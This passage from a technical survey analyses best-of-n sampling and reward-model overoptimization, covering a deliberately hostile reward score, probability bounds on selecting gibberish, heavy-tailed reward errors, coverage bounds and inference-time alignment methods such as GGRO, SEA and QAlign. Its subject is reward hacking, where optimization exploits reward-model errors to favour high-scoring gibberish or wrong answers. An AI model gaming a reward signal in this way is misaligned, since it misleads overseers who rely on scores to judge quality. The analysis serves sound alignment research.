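
All these reward models had accidental flaws. Another experiment made one misaligned on purpose. Small language models wrote solutions to competition math problems, and a weak classifier scored how likely each solution was to be right. Selecting by that score alone often produced the familiar rise and fall in correctness. The experimenter then built a hostile score, which mostly followed the weak classifier but gave a small weight ε to the opposite of a stronger classifier's judgment:

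$$(1-\varepsilon)\,R_{\text{weak}} - \varepsilon\,R_{\text{strong}}$$

Even a very small ε sharply reduced the share of correct solutions, but the weak classifier's score for the winners hardly changed, so anyone monitoring only that score would have missed the drop. The drop may have happened because many solutions in a large pool have nearly the same top score, so a slight preference for wrong ones is enough to decide which of them wins. The experimenter gave no sampling temperature and showed none of the winning solutions. The experimenter also cautioned that a reward model that actively works against its users is rarely the main problem in practice.

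### How many of the winners could be gibberish?

Huang and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues do not measure readability, and the first two groups print no winning answers. So these experiments don't directly show how many winning answers are unreadable at large n.

Accuracy gives a rough upper limit on the share of chosen samples that are gibberish, because gibberish will hardly ever contain the right answer to a word problem. In Yu and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, 71.5% of the samples chosen at n = 512 were right, so at most about 28.5% could have been gibberish. The true share is probably far smaller, since such a model also gets a fair number of these problems wrong in plain English when it is sampled only once.

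The same reasoning does not help on BigBench-Hard, where 98.3% of the winners were wrong. Someone would have to read the wrong answers to find out whether they were readable mistakes, answers in a format that the grading program did not accept, or broken text.

Yu and colleagues provide a clue about what kind of answers these were. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical samples from the base model. Its predictions are worse on unusual samples, so its error measures how unusual an answer is. When they ignored the reward score and chose the most typical of 512 answers, accuracy was 22.1% on BigBench-Hard and 80.3% on GSM8K, compared with 1.7% and 71.5% when they chose by reward score.

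The samples that scored highest under OASST must therefore have been unusual in some way that correlated with being wrong. This agrees with the view that a reward model's errors are larger on text unlike what the base model normally writes, and it suggests that the effect begins well before the text becomes gibberish. The samples could have been unusual in many ways, including odd formatting, excessive length or a switch of language. Yu and colleagues point to formatting and other surface features as known weaknesses of reward models.

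### Nonsense that language models write unprompted

Language models are far more likely to produce some kinds of nonsense than the strings that Kwa and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found by search. They occasionally repeat one sentence until they reach the length limit, switch languages halfway through, or become incoherent. The passage about mussels is a mild example, and it appeared in a single draw.

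A loop may be fairly probable as a string, because after a model has written the same sentence several times, another repetition is often the most likely continuation. Low probability under the base model therefore can't explain why loops aren't chosen.

Sampling settings affect how often such text appears. Many applications lower the temperature or exclude the least likely tokens at each step, which makes sudden breakdowns rarer, though a low temperature can make loops more likely. Aouad and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and allowed any token at every step. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the answer, about one 500-token answer in 2,000 would be broken, and a pool of 8,192 would contain about four. The paper's limit of 1,024 tokens shortens loops but doesn't make them more sensible.

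The one-in-a-million figure is invented. Gao et al., Huang et al. and Aouad et al. don't report how often their base models produce broken text, so the amount their reward models had to filter out is unknown.

If a fraction q of a base model's answers is nonsense, the chance that a pool of n contains at least one such answer is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If q = 1/10,000, the chance that at least one sample is nonsense is about 0.1% with ten samples, 10% with a thousand and 99.8% with 60,000. These figures are also upper limits on how often best-of-n can return nonsense, since it can only choose from the samples it has. At small n, a low rate of breakdown is enough to make the winner almost always readable. At very large n, readability also depends on the reward model scoring broken text below the best of many thousand ordinary answers.

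There is some reason to expect that it will. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Aouad and colleagues, the training pairs were themselves samples from the base model. Any kind of nonsense common enough to appear in a large pool could therefore also have appeared in the training data, where it would usually have lost the comparison. A fault that occurs once in 8,192 samples, just often enough to be likely in one of Aouad and colleagues' pools, would have appeared about 73 times in their largest dataset of 600,000 answers. Gao and colleagues' training data would have contained fewer examples of the rarest faults. One that occurs once in 60,000 samples would have appeared about three times among their 180,000 training answers.

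This protection is weaker when the reward model wasn't trained specifically on samples from the base model, as with the ready-made reward models Huang and colleagues used. A type of breakdown peculiar to one base model could then be common among that model's samples but missing from the reward model's training data.

Small datasets can also miss rare faults. The smallest one that Aouad and colleagues used held only 1,200 answers to two prompts, so a fault that occurs once in 8,192 samples was most likely absent from it. If best-of-n ever selects a base model's own nonsense, a good place to look would be the answers that the proxy trained on this dataset chose at n = 8,192.

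## Theory: what n samples can reach, and what wins among them

The limit on how often best-of-n can return a base model's own nonsense applies to any class of strings. It depends only on the base model and the number of samples, so it holds for every reward model.

### The np bound

Take any class of strings, such as all the gibberish that a given reward model would score above a good answer. Let p be the total probability that the base model gives to the class.

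1. Best-of-n returns one of the n strings it drew, so it can return a member of the class only if at least one draw was a member.
2. One draw misses the class with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so all n miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$.
3. At least one draw therefore lands in the class with probability $1-(1-p)^n$.
4. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, which here is np.

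$$\Pr(\text{winner is in the class}) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^n \;\le\; np$$

Once np passes 1, the simpler form gives no information.

The proof uses only the fact that the winner is one of the n draws, so the bound would hold even if someone built the reward model to pick the worst answer available. It also covers soft best-of-n, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyzes. This variant picks one of the n samples at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its score. At β = 0 it is ordinary sampling, and as β grows it approaches best-of-n.

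For a single string y, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-n returns it. Let F(y) be the chance that one draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two strings have the same score, then

$$\Pr(\text{best-of-}n \text{ returns } y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

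This is the chance that all n draws score no higher than y, minus the chance that they all score lower. For the highest-scoring string, F is 1 and F⁻ is 1 − p, which gives exactly $1-(1-p)^n$. So the class reaches the ceiling exactly when the reward model ranks it above everything else, as it might with the worst kind of gibberish. With ten samples, the chance that a string in the middle of the ranking is the answer falls to about a fiftieth of what the base model gave it.

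### The searched string

Llama would produce the string that Kwa and colleagues found by search, which costs 1,339.7 nats, only about once in $10^{582}$ samples.

Choosing among n samples can make a string at most n times more probable, a gain of log n nats. For a trillion samples, the maximum gain is 27.6 nats. The string's log probability averages about −10 nats per token, so that gain would offset the low probability of fewer than three of its 133 tokens. The chance that the best of a trillion samples is this string is at most $10^{-570}$, and each further tenfold increase in samples adds only 2.3 nats to the maximum gain.

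### KL divergence is a weaker limit

Gao and colleagues measured best-of-n's distance from the base model with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive it, replace each draw's score by its percentile u among all possible draws, from 0 to 1. One draw's percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, while the highest of n has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between the two is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du \;=\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

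The formula would be exact if every string had negligible probability. But a string with probability p covers a range of percentiles of width p, and the output is the same wherever in that range the winning percentile falls. Merging outcomes this way cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, so it cannot raise the KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound and that earlier work was wrong to treat it as an equality.

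A simple counterexample to the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model is a model with two equally probable answers, one of which the reward model prefers. Best-of-n returns the preferred answer with probability $1-2^{-n}$, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

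The formula's error is small when n²δ is far below 1, where δ is the probability of the most probable answer. Long answers easily meet this condition. If no answer has a probability above $10^{-30}$, the formula is off by at most two millionths of a nat even at n = 10¹². The condition fails for short factual answers, such as the answer to "What is the capital of France?", where Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose at around 20 samples.

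Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved the same upper bound without assuming that every string has a different score or that the number of strings is finite. Mroueh also showed that if scores under the base model have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, with standard deviation σ, the average score can rise by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\left(\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}\right)}.$$

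That allows a gain of 3.4 standard deviations at n = 1,000 and only 7.3 at a trillion.

The KL bound is much less useful than the np bound for ruling out gibberish, because KL divergence is an average. The best of a trillion samples has a KL divergence of at most 26.6 nats. A model trained to the same divergence could produce the string found by search in about 2% of its answers. So limiting KL divergence in training doesn't protect against gibberish as well as best-of-n does at the same divergence.

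### Effective support, not support

Under ordinary sampling, every finite string has a positive probability, as *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also notes. Gibberish is therefore in the base model's support, and "support restriction" is the wrong name for the limit that keeps best-of-n readable. The 1,339.7-nat string is in Llama's support, but outside its effective support for any number of samples that anyone could draw.

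Effective support has no sharp boundary. A class with probability 0.1/n appears in about 10% of pools of n samples, one with probability 1/n appears in 63%, and one with probability 10/n appears in almost all of them.

Drawing more samples also turns up rarer answers that the model could already produce, good ones as well as bad. On a set of hard graph-coloring problems, Wu and colleagues found that a base model with 1.5 billion parameters was right 12% of the time with one attempt per problem. With 2,048 attempts, it solved every problem at least once. On a set of leg-counting puzzles, the share it solved rose from 4% with one attempt to 40% with 1,024.

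Truncated sampling sets some probabilities to exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 90%. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer but removes none of them (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026, *The Truncation Blind Spot*).

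Cutting off unlikely tokens has some theoretical justification. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson et al., 2023) proves that dropping tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has nonzero probability in the true distribution of text, which the model only approximates. The threshold also discards some tokens that people use.

Garcés Arias and colleagues measured this loss on books, news reports and Wikipedia articles, averaging over five open models.

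| Sampling rule | Share of human-chosen tokens it makes unreachable |
|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% |
| Nucleus, 90% | 8.0% |
| Nucleus, 95% | 3.9% |

If each token's exclusion were independent of the others, top-50 sampling could produce only about one in 4,700 human-written passages of 100 tokens. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that exclusions can depend on one another, so the real figure may differ a lot. But the truncated support clearly differs from the set of readable texts, since it leaves out most long passages that people have written.

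Truncation does not remove all gibberish either. A rule that drops every token with a probability below 0.0009 would exclude the string found by search, because that string averages ten nats of surprisal per token, so at least one of its tokens must exceed the cutoff of about seven nats. But the rule would still allow repetitive loops, whose tokens are often the most probable ones.

The np bound still holds under truncation or a lower temperature, as long as p is the probability under those sampling settings. These settings can raise p for some strings, such as loops, and reduce it to zero for others, such as random code fragments.

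### The total probability of gibberish

The figure of $10^{582}$ is for one string, but what matters for best-of-n is the total probability of all high-scoring gibberish.

Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{599}$ strings of 133 tokens. Suppose that $10^{570}$ of them were high-scoring gibberish, each about as improbable as the one Kwa and colleagues found. They would make up only one string in $10^{29}$, but their total probability would be $10^{-12}$. A pool of a trillion samples would then have a 63% chance of containing at least one of them.

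We can roughly guess how large such a total could be from measurements by Garcés Arias and colleagues. At an average step in human-written text, tokens with a probability below 0.0009 together held about 6% of the probability. If every step were like that, the chance of drawing 133 such tokens in a row would be 0.06 to the power of 133, or about $10^{-163}$. This is more than $10^{400}$ times the probability of the searched string, but still so small that a trillion samples would almost certainly not include such a run.

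That estimate is probably too low, because the 6% comes from readable text. After a run of nonsense, a language model probably spreads its probability more evenly, so unlikely tokens get a larger share. If their share rose to 50% at every step, the total would be about $10^{-40}$. At 80% it would be about $10^{-13}$, and a trillion samples would have roughly a one-in-eight chance of containing such a string. The 50% and 80% are invented. Only some of these strings would score well, but text can also be gibberish without consisting entirely of unlikely tokens.

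So best-of-n most likely won't produce gibberish like the searched string at any practical n, but the np bound proves this only if the total probability p is shown to be far below 1/n.

Ordinary sampling can't rule out that high-scoring gibberish would win when n is large. If none of m samples belongs to a class of text, the probability of that class could still be up to about 3/m, at 95% confidence. Kwa and colleagues drew 16,000 samples from Llama. Even if someone read them all and found no high-scoring gibberish, its probability could be as high as 1 in 5,300. In that case, the best of 10,000 samples could be gibberish as often as 85% of the time.

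### Estimating very small probabilities

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the alignment research organization ARC, describes two families of methods for estimating such probabilities without drawing enough samples to see the event. ARC studied a model that always gives the same output for the same input, and asked how often random inputs would make it output a particular token. Both ARC's problem and best-of-n involve the same mathematical task of finding the chance that a random string has some property that a program can check. For best-of-n, the property would be that a string scores above the best ordinary answers and that a separate test classifies it as gibberish.

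One family is importance sampling. It draws strings from a different distribution q, under which the event is common, and weights each one by how much more or less probable it is under the original distribution p:

$$\Pr_p(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x\in A]\right].$$

Using a high-reward search as the source for q could give a badly misleading estimate. The generator that Zhang and colleagues trained produces plenty of high-scoring gibberish, but nearly all of it is presumably extremely improbable under any base model. The weights would be close to zero, and so would the estimate, even if the base model could produce a more probable kind of high-scoring gibberish that the generator never wrote. ARC instead built q by starting from p and shifting probability toward inputs that made the target token more likely. This favors strings that are both probable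 and effective, which are the ones that matter for best-of-n.

The other family, activation extrapolation, needs no examples of the event. It fits a simple distribution to the network's internal activations or outputs on ordinary samples, then calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the event.

ARC tested both families of methods on models with one, two and four layers, using events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could use about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for most of the events to occur even once under plain sampling. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and extrapolation also beat plain sampling. But each event was the production of a single output token, and the tokens in each input were independent, so the setting was far simpler than a base model writing a whole answer.

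Later work comes closer to that problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) divides the path to a rare event into rising score levels and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each level from the one below. If one sample in ten reaches each new level, six levels give a probability of one in a million. The paper also found that assuming independence when extrapolating mainly causes overestimates for rare events. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) draws only from the original model but periodically shifts the sampling budget toward unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the event. It tests this method on safety-related tasks with small and modern large models.

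*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that the ideal guide for such a method would be the probability that each unfinished answer eventually leads to the event. This probability is hard to learn from samples, because an event with probability μ appears only about once per 1/μ samples.

Research on memorization has a similar problem: measuring the total probability of a set of strings. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) estimates the probability that a model will reproduce a training passage almost word for word, which is the sum of the probabilities of many near copies. When that sum is small, estimating it reliably with plain sampling takes orders of magnitude more samples than generating one near copy.

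Probabilities as small as $10^{-582}$ are far too small for these methods to estimate, but judging best-of-n doesn't require estimating them. A developer who draws 10,000 samples would only need to know whether the total probability of high-scoring gibberish is above or below about $10^{-6}$, which is within the range that ARC tested. There seems to be no published estimate of that total for any real pair of base model and reward model.

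### Ordinary errors are within reach

The np bound gives almost no protection against wrong answers that the base model often writes. If 30% of its answers to a question are wrong, a set of ten samples has a 97% chance of including at least one wrong answer, so a wrong answer can win up to 97% of the time. Which sample wins depends on the reward model's errors, so a good reward model may choose wrong answers far less often than this, and a bad one may come close to it.

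### Heavy and light tails

Kwa and colleagues write the reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the reward model's error. They prove that the result of selecting strongly for U depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a threshold eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises. Many financial returns are heavy-tailed, while a bell curve is light-tailed.

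One theorem concerns training with a KL penalty. If rewards under the base model are heavy-tailed, some other distribution has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the base model as close to zero as one likes. To construct it, choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of rewards above t to c/t. Each of those rewards is worth more than t, so the average rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about

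$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr(U>t)}.$$

If the chance of exceeding t falls like $e^{-t}$, the logarithm equals t and the KL divergence stays at c nats at any threshold. If it falls like $1/t^3$, the logarithm is 3 log t and the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows. For c = 1 and t = 1,000, it is about 0.02 nats.

If true quality is light-tailed, a distribution this close to the base model can have only slightly better true quality. Kwa and colleagues call the combination of an enormous reward and no real improvement "catastrophic Goodhart". They note that training would not necessarily find such a distribution, since many others also have a high reward.

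Two further theorems cover keeping only the samples whose reward is above a threshold, a procedure closer to best-of-n. They require the error to be independent of true quality and the tails to meet some technical conditions. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality is much lighter-tailed, the average quality of the remaining samples falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises. If the errors are light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

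This is because the reward is the sum of quality and error, and when errors are heavy-tailed, a very high reward most likely comes from a huge error on an average answer. When errors are light-tailed, huge errors are so rare that a good answer with a moderate error is more likely. For example, if quality and error follow independent bell curves centered at zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, an answer with a reward of 10 has an expected quality of 2.

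Independence matters, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. Quality again follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Answers with a quality between −1 and 1 have errors with standard deviation 2, and all other answers have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet at very high thresholds, almost every answer that passes is a mediocre one with a large error. The paper gives the limit of the average quality as 0, but it should be 1, because among the mediocre answers the better ones need slightly smaller errors to pass. Either way, quality stops improving, whereas with independent errors it would keep rising.

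The rewards that Kwa and colleagues measured on Llama's samples looked light-tailed. If a reward model's errors are independent of answer quality, light tails should rule out overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, so that the features a reward model overrates also make answers worse. They also say that the reward models Gao and colleagues used may have had heavier tails, or that a stronger search may find heavy tails in open reward models too.

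The theorems describe limits, but any real reward model has a highest score over strings of a given length. The theorems also don't cover readability, since an answer with a large error could be either gibberish or fluent text with a false claim in it.

### Coverage

Huang and colleagues avoid assumptions about tails and ask how far best-of-n can fall short of some better way of answering. They describe the better way as a distribution π* over answers, and define its coverage coefficient as its average density ratio to the base model:

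$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right].$$

If π* is the base model restricted to good answers, and one in ten of the base model's answers is good, then C = 10. A large C means that the base model rarely writes the kind of answer we want.

Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on samples from the base model, and let quality run from 0 to 1. Once n is large enough compared with C, the shortfall of best-of-n in true quality is at most, up to a constant factor,

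$$\frac{C\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

As n grows, the part with C shrinks because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer, but the part with the square root increases because the pool also contains more answers that the reward model badly overrates.

The square root follows from the same cap on density ratios that keeps out the searched string. The winner's average error equals the average, over the base model's samples, of error times density ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the product of the average squared error and the average squared density ratio. Density ratios average 1 and never exceed $n$, so their average square is at most $n$. The winner's average error is therefore at most $\sqrt{n}$ times the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's samples.

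If we set C = 10 and ε = 0.01 and leave out the constant and the logarithm, both parts equal 0.1 at n = 100. At n = 10,000, the part with C has fallen to 0.001, but the other part has risen to 1, which is the whole range of quality.

Such a total failure can happen. Suppose a reward model is exactly right about every answer except one in 10,000, to which it gives the top score although the answer is worthless. The square root of its average squared error is only 0.01. With ten samples, a worthless answer wins about 0.1% of the time, but with 10,000 samples it wins 63% of the time. The worthless answers can all be fluent. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the shortfall grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$, apart from logarithmic factors, so a better proof could not remove the growing part of the bound.

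The bound is smallest when n is roughly $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, but in practice nobody knows C or ε for a given prompt. A stronger coverage condition gives a better guarantee. If the largest density ratio of π* is at most $C_\infty$, the part of the bound that reflects missing good answers shrinks exponentially, like $e^{-n/C_\infty}$, once n exceeds $C_\infty$. A modest number of samples is then enough, which limits the effect of the reward model's errors. But the largest density ratio is usually much larger than the average one.

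Best-of-n uses the single number n both to find good answers and to limit how hard it selects. Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that separates these two jobs. It aims to return each answer with probability

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\cdot\max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward score, β sets the strength of selection and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. No density ratio can exceed about 1/β, however many samples the algorithm draws. Extra samples only bring it closer to the intended distribution. On GSM8K with OASST, the reward model that made best-of-n worse than a single sample, this algorithm's accuracy did not decline as n grew. Quantilizers, a proposal for AI agents, cap the same ratio.

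Soft best-of-n also weakens selection without reducing the number of samples. Aminian and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments, that it reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor.

### When wrong answers overtake right ones

Yano and colleagues estimate how many samples it takes before wrong answers start to win. Suppose that the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers one with mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The highest of n draws from a bell curve is roughly its mean plus $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one when

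$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\log n}.$$

Solving for n gives the turnover point,

$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

The formula is meant for cases where right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers have the wider spread. If right answers have the wider spread, accuracy approaches 100% as n grows, even if their mean is lower and accuracy dips at first.

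If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, then n* = e⁸, or about 2,980 samples. Doubling the difference in standard deviations to 0.5 lowers n* to about 7, and halving it to 0.125 raises n* to about 80 trillion.

As Yano and colleagues point out, n* is not the best number of samples. It is only a rough estimate of the crossover, because $\sqrt{2\log n}$ overstates how far the highest draw lies above the mean, and because the formula ignores what share of the answers are right. Suppose that half the answers are right, that their scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and that wrong answers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.25. By direct calculation, accuracy peaks at about 74%, near 30 samples. At n*, which is 2,980 here, accuracy is still about 63%, and it falls back to 50% only at roughly 50,000 samples.

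Yano and colleagues use n* to decide when to stop sampling. Without knowing which answers are right, they fit two bell curves to the reward scores and assume that the curve with the higher mean describes the right answers. That assumption is false if the reward model usually gives higher scores to wrong answers.

In the example with 2,980 samples, the np bound limits the chance of returning the string found by search to at most about $10^{-578}$. Wrong answers make up half of the pool, so the bound on returning one of them is practically 100%, and about 37% of the winners are wrong. The winner can therefore be very unlikely to be unreadable and still have a large chance of being readable but wrong.

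## Experiments: strong search held close to ordinary text or images

The gibberish probably doesn't come from following the reward model's gradients, although two of the three searches that found it did so. All three searches were directed, whereas best-of-n only picks from finished samples, so the search method could have mattered more than how improbable the text was. But several newer methods direct the search while still having a language model write most of the text, and their output appears to stay mostly readable. Searches without gradients can also end in nonsense.

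### Gradients that choose one token in ten

In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Hankun Lin and Ruqi Zhang use a reward model's gradient to choose a few tokens and let the base model write the rest. Their method, GGRO, builds an answer one segment at a time:

1. The base model writes a segment, always taking its most probable next token, until it reaches a point where it is unsure how to go on.
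2. The gradient of the segment's score picks a new first token for the segment.
3. The base model writes a new segment from that token.
4. After up to eight versions, GGRO keeps the one with the highest score and moves on to the next segment.

"Unsure" means that the entropy of the next-token probabilities (the average negative log probability, in nats) exceeds a threshold. Thresholds of 1.5 and 2 nats equal the entropy of a choice among about four and seven equally likely tokens, respectively. At 1.5, gradients determined 9.7% of the tokens in answers to a set of harmful requests. The rest were the base model's most probable tokens.

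(The printed formula for step 2 has a minus sign that would pick the token expected to lower the score the most. This is probably a slip, because GGRO's segments scored higher than ones the base model wrote unaided.)

GGRO can reach answers that best-of-n practically never would. Suppose a 256-token answer contains 25 inserted tokens that each lower its log-probability by ten nats, like those in the string that Kwa and colleagues found. Together they lower it by 250 nats, while choosing among 64 samples can raise it by at most 4.2. The real reduction is probably smaller, since GGRO inserts tokens where many continuations are plausible. Either way, the answer should stay readable because the base model follows each inserted token with the most plausible continuation.

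Lin and Zhang tested GGRO with Llama 3.1 8B as the base model. They used the Llama-based Skywork reward model, on which Zhang and colleagues had found gibberish that outscored GPT-5.

| Measure | One answer | Best of 64 | GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (lower is better) | 54.0% | 34.3% | 26.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated from 1 to 10 by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.03 | 8.67 | 8.75 |
| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 84.0% | 92.8% | 94.3% |
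| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro (harder questions in many subjects) | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

GGRO has a large advantage over best-of-n only in the first row. The ARC test had 100 questions, so the gap there is one or two questions. When Gemini compared the helpfulness answers in pairs, GGRO won 45.3% of the time against best-of-64 and lost 44.7%. GGRO was faster on long answers, taking 274 minutes for the ARC questions compared with 1,092 for best-of-64.

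Lin and Zhang did not measure fluency. Judging by the ARC accuracy, at most about 6% of those answers were unreadable, though a right answer can follow garbled reasoning. The figure for harmful requests is not evidence of readability, because the grading program checks only for unsafe content and would rate gibberish as safe.

When Lin and Zhang sampled the inserted token from the probabilities implied by the gradient, instead of taking the most probable one, incoherent tokens were often inserted and ARC accuracy fell to 89%. When they used the base model to choose every token, without gradients, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 26% to 38%, but accuracy on the two question sets fell by only one or two points.

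GGRO's text may also stay readable because the method doesn't optimize the reward very strongly. On MMLU-Pro, GGRO's reward leveled off with more computation, though its accuracy kept rising. Best-of-n's reward kept rising up to 48 samples, while its accuracy peaked early and then fell.

### Setting a price on improbable text

Another way to restrict a search is to let a high score make up for low probability at a fixed rate. The goal is then to draw answers from the distribution

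$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\alpha r(y)},$$

which is also the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. Taking logarithms gives log probability plus α times the reward, so one point of reward offsets α nats.

At α = 10, the string that Kwa and colleagues found would gain about 26 nats from scoring 2.6 points above average. That is far less than its penalty of about 1,340 nats, which is over a thousand nats more than the penalty for an ordinary reply of that length.

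The reward can multiply the total probability of a class of strings by at most $e^{\alpha g}$, where g is the gap between the highest score in the class and the base model's average. The best gibberish of Zhang and colleagues scored about 26 points above GPT-5's average. A gap of 26 points allows a factor of up to $10^{23}$ at α = 2 and $10^{113}$ at α = 10. Best-of-n can multiply the probability by at most n, so a high α restricts the search far less than any feasible number of samples does.

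*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to try to sample from this distribution with α = 10. Its method, Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA), starts from an answer by the base model and stores a number for every vocabulary entry at every position. At each step, it shifts these numbers in the direction that raises the log probability plus ten times the reward, and adds random noise. After the last step, it converts the numbers into tokens.

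Two further steps keep the text ordinary. At each position, SEA allows only the base model's top-ranked tokens, ten for most tasks and a thousand for math. The base model then rewrites the result, with instructions to remove repetition and finish incomplete sentences. This rewrite would probably make the output readable even if the search had gone badly wrong.

The rewritten text is still a little rough. When asked what the physics laboratory CERN did in 2012, SEA produced an answer that was ungrammatical but not gibberish: "Which is the fundamental particle predicted but the Standard Model of particle physics." The best of 64 samples was a grammatical sentence about the discovery of the Higgs boson.

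Yuan and colleagues report large gains from SEA over best-of-n. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of harmful answers to 520 harmful requests fell from 66% to 44% with the best of 64 samples and to 6% with SEA. Another 1-billion-parameter model got 27.5% of competition math problems right with one answer, 16% with the best of 64 and 32% with SEA. SEA also had the highest average reward on the math problems, so a higher reward doesn't always mean a worse answer, even under a reward model that lowered best-of-n's accuracy.

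The baselines look odd, however, because the best of eight samples had a lower average reward than a single answer on the same math problems. That should not happen if both used the same sampling settings, so the single answers may have been sampled at a lower temperature.

Lin and Zhang got a less favorable result when they ran SEA. Its helpfulness rating was 7.34, below the 8.03 for one ordinary answer. They blame the lower rating on incoherent text caused by changing the numbers directly. Lin and Zhang were comparing SEA with their own method, but Yuan and colleagues were likewise comparing their own method, SEA, with best-of-n.

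None of Yuan and colleagues' measures captures fluency. Their diversity score is the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are not repeats. SEA scored 0.90 on one set of questions and the best of 64 samples scored 0.81, but a string of random words would score close to 1.

SEA's reported KL divergence from the base model is 3.91 nats, about the same as for the best of 128 samples. The best-of-n figures match the usual formula for whole answers. But in a worked example with about 50 token positions, SEA moved the probabilities by 5 to 8 nats at each position, which would add up to at least 250 nats if the positions were independent. The 3.91 figure is probably an average per token or some other quantity, so it does not show that SEA stays as close to the base model as best-of-n does.

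### Redrawing the ending

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, aim for the same kind of distribution without gradients. Their method, QAlign, starts with one answer from the base model and then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random position in the current answer and keep everything before it.
2. Have the base model write a new ending.
3. Replace the current answer y with the new one y′ with probability

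$$\min\left\{1,\; e^{\alpha\,(r(y') - r(y))}\,\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\},$$

where |y| is the length of y in tokens.

At α = 2, QAlign would accept a new answer of the same length that scores one point lower about 14% of the time. The base model's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance formula because the base model proposes each ending in proportion to its probability. Faria and Smith used α = 1 for a reward model trained on math and α = 2 for a general one.

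More computation brings QAlign's samples closer to a fixed distribution, whereas a larger n makes best-of-n favor high scores more strongly. Faria and Smith show that if scores follow a bell curve, best-of-n samples from roughly the same distribution as QAlign, but with an α that rises with n. For scores with a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives an α of about 3.1 at a thousand samples and 4.8 at a million.

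One experiment used grade-school math, with up to 4,096 answers per problem. Best-of-n was ahead of QAlign for a while, but then its error rate began to rise while QAlign's kept falling. With a general reward model and 1,024 answers per question, the average results over five sets of tasks were as follows:

| Method | How it picks the final answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Highest reward | 53.5% |
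| Weighted majority vote | Most common answer, with votes weighted by reward | 59.2% |
| Majority vote | Most common answer, ignoring reward | 62.3% |
| QAlign | Most common answer among its accepted samples | 67.1% |

For the one set of open-ended tasks, the voting methods chose the answer that overlapped most with the others.

Most of QAlign's lead over best-of-n could come from voting, since plain majority voting without the reward model gains almost nine points. The fairer comparison is with weighted voting, which uses the same reward model on independent samples. QAlign beats it by about eight points.

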